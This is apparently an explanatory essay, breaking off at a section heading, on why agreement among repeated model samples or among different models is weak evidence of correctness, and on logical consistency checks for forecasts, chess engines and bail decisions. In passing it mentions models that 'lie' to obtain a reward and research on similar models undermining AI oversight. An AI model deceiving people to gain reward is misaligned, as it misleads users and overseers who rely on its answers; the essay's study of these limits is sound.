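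Unlike the vote share, semantic entropy depends on how often the model gives each answer, not just the most common one. Suppose one model splits evenly between two answers, while another gives its most common answer half the time and five others 10% of the time each. Both have a vote share of 50%, but the first has an entropy of 0.69 nats and the second 1.50.

The grouping can go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some samples gave 1998 while others gave 1 October 1998. The method treated these as different answers and reported uncertainty, although the samples didn't disagree.

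Longer texts are harder still, because two biographies may agree on some facts and differ on others. For these, the researchers split each text into claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of the model's answers to those questions. Policy advice would need something similar.

They evaluated the method with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect AUROC is 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Across 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, P(True) 0.698, and an entropy based on exact wording 0.691.

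Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only confabulations, their term for answers that are wrong and arbitrary. An arbitrary answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D.

Their definition of confabulation excludes errors that a model makes consistently because of a misconception in its training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and cases in which a model "lies" to obtain a reward. Their tests counted all wrong answers, including these, so they regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. This is reasonable, but 0.790 is still the relevant figure for a user who wants to avoid every kind of error.

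### Errors that every sample repeats

*Too Consistent to Detect* studies consistent errors, which semantic entropy was not designed to find. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. They counted an error as consistent only if all 16 responses agreed, so a single different answer made it "inconsistent".

One study tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four sizes of Llama, from 1 to 70 billion, on SciQ, a set of science questions, and TriviaQA. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, where the wrong answer varies between samples. The number of self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer, stayed about the same or rose slightly. Disagreement among samples therefore reveals a smaller proportion of the errors that larger models make.

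Unanimous answers can become more reliable as models grow, even if self-consistent errors remain equally frequent. Suppose a small model answers 400 questions unanimously and gets 100 of them wrong, while a larger one answers 800 unanimously and also gets 100 wrong. The error rate among unanimous answers falls from 25% to 12.5%.

The researchers also tested how well existing methods detect each type of error. For each of four models, they built two test sets with equal numbers of wrong answers. The wrong answers were all inconsistent errors in one set and all self-consistent errors in the other. The table gives the range of AUROC scores over the four models and both sources of questions.

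| Detection method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the response | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy fails here almost by definition, because the researchers selected errors on which every sample agreed. The entropy of these errors should be close to zero, so correct answers can only tie with them or look less certain. P(True) and the classifier don't measure agreement, so their lower scores are more informative and suggest that these errors are harder to recognise in general. The classifier did best, but it needs training questions with known answers and access to the model's internal state.

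Adding a classifier that reads a second model's internal state raised the range on self-consistent errors to 0.81–0.93. The researchers tried this because different models seldom shared such errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

### High agreement on graduate-level science questions

Ding's main experiment measures the error rate among answers with high agreement. He analysed samples that 53 people had collected for a graduate computer science course. Each person wrote their own prompts for an assigned set of questions, which overlapped with other people's sets. Each entry in his data is one person's 50 samples for one question from one model with one type of prompt.

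The most relevant comparison covers 182 GPQA Diamond questions and gpt-4.1, which Ding calls the frontier model, though the logged version dates from April 2025. There are 450 entries for gpt-4.1 because several people often sampled the same question. Agreement was at least 80% in 77% of the entries, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement entries (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%).

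| Model and prompt | Majority correct, all entries | Entries with agreement of at least 80% | Of those, majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano, direct answer | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, direct answer | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, chain of thought | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| gpt-4.1, direct answer | 48% | 77% | 48% |

For gpt-4.1, high agreement was a poor indicator of correctness. The majority was right in 48% of all entries and in 52% of those with high agreement, which implies about 35% for the rest. With chain of thought, gpt-4.1-mini was right in 72% of its high-agreement entries and in a little under 40% of the others. This difference matters because majority voting normally uses chains of thought, while the prompts behind Ding's 48% didn't ask for them.

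Some of the agreement may also come from the options' letters rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the answer options on 48 questions, gpt-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 56% of them. Both gpt-4.1 and the mini model also chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. A vote share of 90% for "C" may therefore partly reflect C's position in the list. This dependence on order fits the definition of s(x, a), since reordering the options changes the prompt x.

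Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with logged model versions and again found that gpt-4.1's answers agreed with each other more than the mini model's did, though the two models were equally accurate. In a smaller test of Anthropic's Claude models, with ten samples per question, Opus 4.7 reached at least 80% agreement on 88% of questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6, 20% of the high-agreement answers were wrong.

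These error rates may be too high. Opus 4.7's overall score of 58% seems low for such a recent model, and Ding acknowledges that a minority of the questions appear ambiguous or mislabelled. The official answer to one of them is B, but gpt-4.1 and all three Claude models chose D. If the official answer is wrong, a correct and unanimous answer counts as a confident error.

A faulty answer key would also make different models appear to share errors. On the 14 questions that both gpt-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option ten times, nearly twice as often as their general preferences for particular letters would predict. This overlap is much higher than the 9.6% in *Too Consistent to Detect*, but Ding counted only questions that both models missed, with three wrong options to choose from. The 9.6% figure covers all of one model's self-consistent errors on questions with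 open answers.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Ding's data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. They report that agreement predicts correctness with AUROC scores between 0.61 and 0.85, and call it "graded evidence, not certification".

They also asked how much agreement on wrong answers would arise if a model had a favourite answer to each question and every sample were an independent draw. They estimated the favourites from other people's samples of the same question and simulated the votes. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. For five open models with one fixed procedure, it reproduced practically all of the agreement.

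The remainder in Ding's data may come from the different prompts people wrote. Allowing the most likely answer to vary between people's samples more than accounted for it. But Zhang and colleagues tested no model under both procedures, so they can't separate the procedure's effect from the models'. Either way, most of the agreement on wrong answers is to be expected, because samples tend to agree on a wrong answer when it is the most likely one.

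### What low and high agreement rule out

Low agreement can prove that some samples are wrong, even when the correct answer is unknown. If only one answer can be right and the most common answer gets k of m votes, at least m − k samples must be wrong. For example, if the most common answer gets 14 of 40 votes, at least 26 samples are wrong.

The guarantee holds only if there is one right answer. Two different pieces of policy advice may both be sound, and "1998" and "1 October 1998" can both be correct. The guarantee also doesn't show that the answer with the most votes is wrong. For the underconfident base models on GSM8K, that answer was almost always right.

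High agreement doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct. When all 40 samples agree, they could all be right or all be wrong. Every sample comes from the same model and the same prompt, so the samples can share an error.

In the official's case, either 4 or 36 of her 40 samples will be wrong, depending on inflation in 2028. If all 40 had said yes, either 0 or 40 would be wrong.

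## Why repeated samples are not independent evidence

Treating 40 samples as 40 independent advisers leads to overconfidence. Suppose the official knows from past yes-or-no forecasts that a single sample from her model is right 60% of the time. If her samples were independent advisers with that accuracy, each yes would multiply the odds that inflation stays below 3% by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each no would divide them by 1.5. Starting from even odds, 36 yeses and 4 noes would bring her to 1.5³² to one, or about 430,000 to one, which is far more certainty than anyone should have about inflation in 2028.

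### The tempting argument

Spelled out, the reasoning has three steps.

1. Each sample is more likely to be right than wrong.
2. The samples are independent, because each starts afresh and none can see another.
3. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a large majority of such voters is almost certain to be right.

Condorcet published the theorem in 1785. In the modern form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out, n voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem has two premises. Competence means that every voter is right with the same probability p, which is above 1/2. Independence means that learning whether some voters are right doesn't change the chance that another one is. The probability of a correct majority is then

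P(majority correct) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. For odd n, this probability rises with n and approaches 1. With p at 60%, it is about 90% for 41 voters and 98% for 101. The votes behave like tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth, and after enough tosses the share of correct ones is almost certain to be close to p, and therefore above one half.

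### Where the argument goes wrong

The theorem is sound, so the mistake must lie in how people apply it. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, examines the same argument about a panel of judges and concludes that its two premises, competence and independence, can't both be justified at once. The judges seem competent because they reach the right verdict in most criminal cases, but this is a claim about a case picked at random from many. Their votes seem independent because the judges in a single case all have the same evidence, and nothing else connects their votes as long as they don't look at each other's ballots. This second claim holds only for a particular case with its particular evidence.

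The argument about samples fails for the same reason. On one fixed question, with the same model, prompt and settings, the samples are independent because only the random draws differ. But each sample's chance of being right is then the model's accuracy on that question, which could be 90% or 10% even if its average accuracy is 60%. Across questions picked at random, each sample does have a 60% chance of being right, but the samples are no longer independent. If the first sample is wrong, the question is probably one the model tends to get wrong, so the second sample is more likely to be wrong too.

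Assuming the model is competent on her particular question won't help the official. If 90% of the samples say inflation will stay below 3%, each sample had about a 90% chance of being right if it does, and about a 10% chance if it doesn't. She can't tell which without already knowing the answer. Dietrich suggests that finding out whether voters are competent on a specific problem may be even harder than solving the problem.

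The 36 to 4 split is evidence against treating the 40 answers as independent advisers who are each right 60% of the time. Such advisers would usually split about 24 to 16, and a split as lopsided as hers would occur about once in 35,000 questions. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often independent advisers should disagree. Even with 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, at least two will disagree with the rest on about 61% of questions. If a real panel disagrees less than predicted, its members may depend on each other, although easy questions and unequal accuracy can also reduce disagreement.

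### Three witnesses and three samples

Suppose three witnesses, each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, give the same answer. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%, and all three are wrong with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. When they agree, they are therefore right in 0.512/(0.512 + 0.008), or 98.5%, of cases. For K independent advisers who all agree, Sasahara and colleagues give the general formula

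P(correct | all K agree) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᴷ).

With ten witnesses, the figure is above 99.9999%. Each additional witness helps because witnesses make mistakes for their own reasons, such as a bad angle or poor eyesight, and ten people are unlikely to make the same mistake for separate reasons.

Suppose a model gives the same answer every time it is asked a given yes-or-no question, and its answers are right on 80% of such questions. Three agreeing samples are then right 80% of the time, and so are 3,000. The samples after the first add no evidence that the answer is right, because they could be predicted from the first.

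Real models seldom give the same answer every time, so the first few samples do add some evidence. Suppose a model gives the correct answer with probability 95% on four questions out of five and with probability 5% on the fifth. A single sample is right 77% of the time. If three samples agree, their answer is right 80.0% of the time, and further agreeing samples barely raise that figure. The extra samples have removed the small risk that the official drew an untypical answer, but she can't tell from them whether her question is one the model usually gets wrong.

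### How many votes 40 samples are worth

The amount of dependence can be expressed as a correlation. Let c be the probability that a sample is right on a given question, and let p be the average of c over all questions. If we pick a question at random and draw two samples, the correlation between the first being right and the second being right is

r = Var(c) / (p(1 − p)),

where Var(c) is the variance of c across questions. If the model is equally accurate on every question, r is 0. For the perfectly firm model, r is 1, and for the model with probabilities of 95% and 5% it is 0.73.

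The share of correct votes among n samples has a variance of p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, whereas m independent votes would give p(1 − p)/m. Setting these equal gives the effective number of votes:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

When the correlation r between votes is 0.5, 40 votes count as about 1.95 independent ones. More samples can't raise this number above 2, because it approaches 1/r as the number of votes grows. At r = 0.73, 40 votes count as about 1.35.

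This formula measures how precisely the votes estimate the model's average accuracy, not how often the majority is right. Suppose model A is always right on half of all questions and right 60% of the time on the rest. Model B is right 90% of the time on four questions out of five and 40% of the time on the fifth. Both average 80% and have r = 0.25, so 40 samples count as 3.7 votes for either. But with enough samples, majority voting would make model A right on every question and leave model B at 80%, because only model A's most probable answer is always correct.

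### Five ways of counting the votes

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether any way of combining samples makes models more truthful. They used five open models, with 4 to 235 billion parameters, and four sets of yes-or-no or true-or-false questions. For each question, model and type of prompt, they drew 25 samples at a temperature of 0.7 and 25 at 1.0.

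They compared five rules for choosing an answer: a simple majority, the highest stated confidence, votes weighted by stated confidence, votes weighted by how popular the model expected each answer to be, and the "Surprisingly Popular" algorithm, which picks whichever answer gets more votes than the voters predicted. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The 80% who wrongly say yes expect 95% of people to say yes, while the 20% who know the capital is Harrisburg expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction is 92%, but only 80% say yes, so the algorithm picks no.

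None of the five rules consistently did better than a single sample. The table compares single samples with a simple majority at temperature 1.0 and gives the range across models.

| Test | Questions | Accuracy of one sample | Change with a majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (factual questions) | 100 | 61% to 80% | −0.1 to +5.9 points |
| Com2Sense (common sense) | 100 | 52% to 76% | −23.8 to +1.5 points |
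| Predict-the-Future (forecasts) | 100 | 49% to 53% | −3.9 to +1.2 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 35 | 10% to 28% | −3.1 to +1.6 points |

The study used so few questions that the 95% confidence intervals for most of the majority-vote scores extend about ten points in either direction, so it could easily have missed a gain of two or three points. Each test also has its own problems.

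The large drops in accuracy on Com2Sense look like a processing error. One model's accuracy falls from 65.0% to 41.2%, which is possible only if the correct answer still received at least 40% of the votes, on average, on the questions where it lost. With votes that close, the winner should often have changed between the two temperatures, but the leading answer changed in only 1.5% of cases on this test.

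Humanity's Last Exam includes only questions that leading models had already failed. On yes-or-no questions that pass this filter, models usually give the wrong answer more often than the right one, which helps explain why every model scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. The filter also helps explain why choosing the opposite of the Surprisingly Popular answer scored 80%. The test shows that voting can't correct a shared mistake, but with only 35 questions selected this way, it gives a poor estimate of how common such mistakes are.

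The failure of voting on the forecasting questions isn't evidence of correlated errors. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call these questions the clearest negative test because the events happened after the models' training data ended. But single samples were right only about half the time, no better than coin tosses, and if the models know nothing about the outcomes, voting will fail even when the votes are independent.

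Across all four tests, the leading answer changed between temperatures in 2.9% of cases. The researchers take this as a sign that a higher temperature doesn't make samples independent. They are right, but the result was largely predictable because their prompts asked for only one word. Temperature changes how far apart the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are without changing which is larger, so a model that answers at once can change its leading answer only by chance, when the votes are close. With a chain of thought, temperature can change which answer leads, so this experiment is a limited guide to the chain-of-thought voting that Wang and colleagues introduced.

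### Whether voting in mathematics needs a verifier

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues acknowledge that combining samples works in mathematics. They attribute this to verifiers, programs such as proof checkers that can test each answer and reject the wrong ones. They think extra samples help only where a verifier exists, because otherwise the samples merely repeat shared misconceptions.

Using an oracle to select correct answers can't explain the success of majority voting. Wang and colleagues got PaLM's 18-point gain on GSM8K just by counting final answers, and used the answer key only to score the result afterwards. A verifier is more like an oracle because it can select a correct answer that only one sample gave.

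The results in *Consensus is Not Verification* suggest a simpler explanation. Voting works on MATH, a set of competition problems, because the model's most probable answer is usually correct. With 200 samples for each of 128 MATH problems, the most common answer was wrong on between 3.9% and 25.8% of the problems, depending on the model. On AIME, a harder competition, the most common answer was wrong on up to 75.8% of problems, so voting would do badly there even though AIME's whole-number answers are just as easy to check.

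When the most common answer to a MATH problem was wrong, it accounted for 65% to 87% of all the wrong responses. These figures are high partly because of how the problems were selected, since a wrong answer can't win unless many samples share it. But on AIME problems selected in the same way, the figure was only 20% to 63%. When a wrong answer wins with a small share of the votes, the disagreement is at least visible. On MATH, a wrong answer would more often have had a large majority.

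The model's most probable answer is right on many mathematics questions and wrong on many others, and the same is presumably true of economic forecasting. A verifier would help with both kinds of question, as long as at least one sample is right, but nobody has a verifier for forecasts of inflation in 2028.

### Asking different models

If samples from one model share its mistakes, asking several models should help to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

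*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. It used the stored answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions, and of 349 models to about 12,000 questions, most of which had ten options. Pairs of models agreed on 60% of their joint errors among the 71 models and 42% among the 349. If models picked among the wrong options at random, the figures would be 33% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for company and design.

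Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, because question writers deliberately include tempting wrong options, which people choose too. Faulty answer keys may also contribute to the trend with accuracy, because they account for a larger share of apparent errors as models improve. But they seem unlikely to explain most of the agreement, because nearly every pair of models was above the baseline, including pairs of weak models.

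Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. If A is the agreement between two models and E is the agreement expected from independent models that are equally accurate, their similarity is

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E).

For example, two independent models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would both be right on 64% of them and give the same wrong answer on 1.3%, so their expected agreement, E, is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is 0.28. The researchers' version uses the probabilities the models assign to each option instead of just their chosen answers. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. Similarity was higher among more capable models. Harder questions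 increased similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend.

Models that all get a question wrong don't always choose the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 ten-option questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. Across these questions, the share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer was spread fairly evenly from about 23%, the level expected by chance, to 100%. Polling all 37 models would have shown obvious disagreement on some questions but produced a unanimous wrong answer on others.

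Models sometimes agree for reasons unrelated to knowledge, so their agreement isn't always evidence that an answer is right. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, but the choices of some pairs of models had a correlation as high as 0.35. The researchers attribute this to tendencies that the models share. A simpler possibility is that a capital C in the string nudges several models towards option C. The experiment can't show how much this kind of agreement matters on real questions.

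In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. This comparison is a little unfair to the vote, because identifying the best model requires the answer key. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. The study also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions and concludes that the group "knows" the answer. But this is an oracle score, and with 15 models it could include many lucky guesses.

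### What partial independence is worth

Additional opinions can still be useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it plausible that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones, but rejects the idea that huge groups are infallible. Dietrich reports that Ladha proved a result of this kind in 1993. Under certain conditions, a majority of correlated voters is more likely to be right than a single voter, but its reliability usually stays below certainty however large the group becomes.

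Suppose the official consults three different models that are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. One question in ten misleads all three, perhaps because the same false claim appears throughout their training data. On the other questions, their errors are independent. The table compares these models with three fully independent witnesses and with three samples from one firm model.

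| | One answer is right | Majority of three is right | Three agreeing answers are right | Majority of very many is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent witnesses | 80% | 89.6% | 98.5% | Close to 100% |
| Different models with shared traps | 80% | 86.9% | 86.2% | 90% |
| One firm model, sampled repeatedly | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The three models provide more than two thirds of the gain that independent witnesses would. That is a worthwhile gain for two additional queries, and much larger than the official would get by asking one firm model again. Goel and colleagues found other evidence that differences between models are useful. When they trained larger models on smaller models' answers, the larger models improved more if the two had initially made less similar mistakes.

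The official could check how independent her models are by counting how often a second model is wrong on old forecasts that the first one got wrong. In this example, that happens 56% of the time, compared with 20% for independent models. The 60% that Kim and colleagues found doesn't measure this, because they looked only at cases where both models were wrong. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong models always give the same answer.

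Shared traps can also make a unanimous answer less reliable than a majority answer. When the three models in the example split two to one, the majority is right 88.9% of the time, slightly more often than when all three agree. This is because a unanimous answer might come from a trap, which a split rules out.

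## Checking answers to logically related questions

A second model, like a second sample, gives the official another answer to the same question. A consistency check compares answers to different questions, such as the model's 70% probability for inflation below 3% and its 60% probability for inflation below 4%.

### The formal definition

Fluri and colleagues put this in general terms. Suppose that whenever some inputs x₁, x₂, … stand in a relation P, their true answers must stand in a relation Q. The true answers may be unknown, but people must be able to verify P for the questions and Q for any proposed answers. A model f is consistent with respect to P and Q if, for all inputs,

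P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

For the two inflation questions, P holds when both questions are about the same country and year but the second has a higher threshold. Q holds when the second probability is at least as high as the first. The true answers must satisfy Q and the model's answers don't, so at least one of the model's answers is wrong, though the definition doesn't show which.

Testing a few inputs can't establish that a model is consistent, because the definition covers all inputs, though a single violation is enough to show that it isn't.

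### Metamorphic testing

Software testers faced the same difficulty decades earlier. They normally compare a program's output with the correct result, whose source they call a test oracle, but some programs have no oracle. If a program computes sines to 100 digits, a tester may have no other source for the digits of sin 1.234. But sin(π − x) equals sin x for every x, so she can run the program on 1.234 and on π − 1.234 and compare the outputs. If they differ by more than a rounding error, at least one is wrong.

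Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced this method in 1998 under the name metamorphic testing. The rule that connects the outputs is a metamorphic relation. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing programs that learn by trial and error, defines it for two inputs x and y. With F for the program under test, the definition is

rᵢ(x, y) ⟹ rₒ(F(x), F(y)).

This has the same form as the definition above, and Fluri and colleagues describe their checks as an instance of metamorphic testing. They say they add a focus on answers that are beyond human knowledge, not just hard to obtain.

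*Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024) calls metamorphic relations "necessary properties". A correct program must have them, but a faulty one may too. For example, a program that returns 0 for every x passes the sine test.

### Four rules for forecasts

Fluri and colleagues wrote four kinds of check for forecasts.

**Negation.** Either women will hold more than half of the seats in the US Senate in 2035, or they will hold half or fewer. The two probabilities must add up to 1, and the size of a violation is how far their sum is from 1.

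In the **paraphrase** check, a model should give the same probability to different wordings of one question. One example asks in four ways whether armed conflict between the United States and China will cause at least 100 deaths before 2050, but one of the wordings uses "casualties" instead of "deaths". Casualties often include the wounded, so a careful forecaster could give that version a higher probability, and the check would record a false violation. The researchers checked GPT-4's paraphrases by hand but acknowledge that they may have missed some that differ slightly in meaning.

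**Monotonicity.** Barring an annulled record, the men's 100-metre world record can only get faster. A model that forecasts it for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040 should therefore never give a slower time for a later year. The researchers score the order of the five forecasts from 0 (correct) to 1 (exactly reversed). The score ignores the size of an error, so an error of a hundredth of a second can count as much as an error of a whole second.

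**Bayes' rule.** For any two events A and B,

P(A | B) · P(B) = P(B | A) · P(A),

because both sides equal the probability that A and B both happen. One example takes A as a Republican victory in the 2024 presidential election and B as a Republican win in the popular vote. If a model puts A at 50%, B at 40%, and B at 60% given A, then the chance of both is 30%. It must then put A at 75% given B.

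The researchers chose rules that always hold, or nearly so. They describe this as favouring soundness (every violation is a real error) over completeness (finding as many errors as possible). A looser rule, such as one requiring similar inflation forecasts for two similar countries, would flag more forecasts, but someone would have to judge whether each difference was a mistake.

### How many answers must be wrong

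Suppose the official asks a model 100 yes-or-no questions and the negation of each, and in 20 of the 100 pairs it gives the same answer twice. The correct answers to a question and its negation are always opposite, so each of those 20 pairs contains exactly one wrong answer. In each of the other 80 pairs, the answers are either both right or both wrong. The model has therefore given between 20 and 180 wrong answers, or 10% to 90% of the 200.

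In general, if a model breaks the rule in v of n pairs, at least v and at most 2n − v of its 2n answers are wrong. With no violations, the error rate can be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because the model could have answered every question correctly or every question incorrectly. At the other extreme, a model that says yes to all 200 questions violates every pair, so exactly half of its answers are wrong.

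The minimum error rate depends on the pairs being true negations. If the official discovers that 5 of the 20 violated pairs are not, only 15 errors remain certain, and the minimum falls from 10% to 7.5%.

Other consistency rules can reveal less. If a model names two different authors when asked in two ways who wrote a novel, at least one answer is wrong, but both may be. If it answers yes to three wordings of a yes-or-no question and no to a fourth, either one answer is wrong or three are.

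Passing a consistency check could still mean that errors are less likely, if wrong answers tend to conflict with each other more than right ones do. Researchers can't establish this tendency by logic, so they have to measure it on questions with known answers.

### What makes a probability wrong

No single outcome can refute a forecast of 70%, because events that a good forecaster gives a 70% chance should fail to happen 30% of the time. So it is less clear what "wrong on at least one question" means when the answers are probabilities.

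For a forecasting question, the true answer can be defined as the probability that an ideal forecaster would give with the information available at the time. This is more useful than defining it as the outcome, 1 or 0, because then every forecast other than 100% or 0% would be wrong, and a consistency check would add nothing. Nobody knows the ideal forecaster's probabilities, but they obey the laws of probability, so if a model's forecasts break those laws, at least one of them differs from the ideal.

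A reader who doubts that such an ideal exists can instead use the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome (lower is better). The table compares the model's forecasts of 70% and 60% with a forecast of 65% for both questions.

| Inflation in 2028 | Score of 70% and 60% | Score of 65% and 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | 0.1250 | 0.1225 |
| From 3% to just below 4% | 0.3250 | 0.2725 |
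| 4% or higher | 0.4250 | 0.4225 |

The coherent pair scores better whatever inflation turns out to be, so in this sense the original pair is wrong even before the outcome is known. But 65% may still be a poor forecast, and two of the three improvements are tiny. Paleka and colleagues score violations in a related way, by the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from incoherent forecasts.

### Chess engines

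Fluri and colleagues first tried their checks in 2023 on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. Leela rates each position from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to 1 (a win). In a position with no pawns and no castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't affect who should win, so the rating should stay the same.

The researchers generated 200,000 such positions, applied seven rotations and reflections to each, and recorded the largest difference in rating. This difference was above 0.05 in 20.2% of positions and above 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. They also checked whether Leela's rating stayed consistent after the move it recommended. In one position from a master-level game, Leela rated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, it rated Black's chance at 0%.

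Faults this rare are hard to find by picking positions at random, so the researchers wrote a program that repeatedly altered and recombined the positions with the largest disagreements. With Leela searching more deeply than before, differences above 0.5 appeared in 0.05% of random positions and in 0.2% to 0.5% of the positions the program generated. The higher figures show that more faults exist than random testing suggests, but they don't estimate how often a player would encounter one.

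Directed search made a much bigger difference with a language model that predicted whether a case involved a breach of the European Convention on Human Rights. Rewording a randomly chosen fact changed the prediction only when the predicted probability of a breach was already close to 50%. Rewording the fact to which the model gave the most weight reversed half of its predictions of no breach, but only 7% of its predictions of a breach. Finding that fact required access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models usually don't have.

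Their comparison of two versions of Stockfish, another leading engine, separates consistency from playing strength. One version evaluates positions with a neural network and the other with a formula written by human experts. When the two are equally strong, the formula version searches many more positions per move, and it was more consistent. The researchers then reduced its search to match the neural version's, which made it lose most of its games against that version. They expected that this would not necessarily make it less consistent, since a system can "fail consistently". The table gives the share of positions with a difference above 0.5.

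| Check | Neural network | Formula, equal strength | Formula, equal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended move | 1.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Swapping the two sides | 0.9% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Forced move | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Rotation and reflection | 1.8% | 0.4% | 6.9% |

On the checks for recommended moves and swapped sides, the much weaker player was almost exactly as consistent as the stronger one, so a tester could not have told from those two results which version would win. The weaker player was less consistent on the other two checks.

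In chess, too, a violation needn't be a programming fault. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) recount in *Beyond Accuracy* that an earlier team found that Stockfish violated all of the team's metamorphic relations in tests on more than 40,000 positions. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) reproduced those results but found far fewer violations when they let the engine search more deeply or used positions from real games. They conclude that the method is "not yet an effective technique for finding faults of Stockfish".

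Both findings can be true, because a shallow search gives a rough estimate, and two rough estimates of equivalent positions will sometimes differ. When they do, at least one is inaccurate, but the program may be working as its developers intended. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) examines how testers can use their data to refine the rules, which makes sense if a violation can come from a badly chosen rule.

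### Forecasts and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues ran their four forecasting checks on two OpenAI models. They asked each question several times and took the median answer. They counted a violation as strong if its score was above 0.2. The table shows the share of strong violations at temperature 0.

| Check | Sets of questions | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
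| Paraphrase | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The control with repeated questions showed that randomness explains only a small part of these figures. Some of GPT-3.5-turbo's worst failures on negation were simple slips in which it missed the word "not", or reasoned correctly about the negated question but then gave the probability of the original event.

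GPT-4's 58.8% on Bayes' rule and 10.9% on negation aren't comparable, because a smaller inconsistency counts as a violation of Bayes' rule. The score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of 0.04 reaches the threshold of 0.2. If a model puts A and B at 50% each, its two conditional probabilities need to be only 8 percentage points apart. On negation, the sum of the two probabilities has to be 20 points away from 100%. GPT-4 may still have done worse on Bayes' rule, but the table exaggerates the difference.

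The researchers also tried instructing GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and answer the two together. Strong violations fell to 2.9% on negation but rose to 17.3% on paraphrases and 68.6% on Bayes' rule. Each increase amounts to five sets of questions and could be chance, but there is no sign that the improvement on negation spread to the other rules. This matters because a tester can check only a finite number of rules, and a model that follows those may still violate others.

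For the bail decisions, the researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 real US suspects. They made ten altered copies of each record, five more serious and five less, for example by adding an earlier conviction. Whatever the right decision is, a court shouldn't deny a suspect bail but grant it if his record were worse. Earlier studies had asked whether the suspect would reoffend. The researchers asked about bail instead because they weren't certain that an extra crime always raises the risk of reoffending, and if it doesn't, the rule would be unsound for that question.

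The researchers found violations for 78 suspects, or 5%. However, the model sometimes declined to decide, and they counted a change from "no" to "undecided" for a worse record as a violation. The model switched between yes and no in only 10 cases, or 0.6%. The researchers suggest that violations were rare because each record contains only a handful of facts, which makes it easy to apply a simple rule. A model that denied bail to everyone would have had no violations.

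### Results for models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models still contradict themselves, but how often depends heavily on the check.

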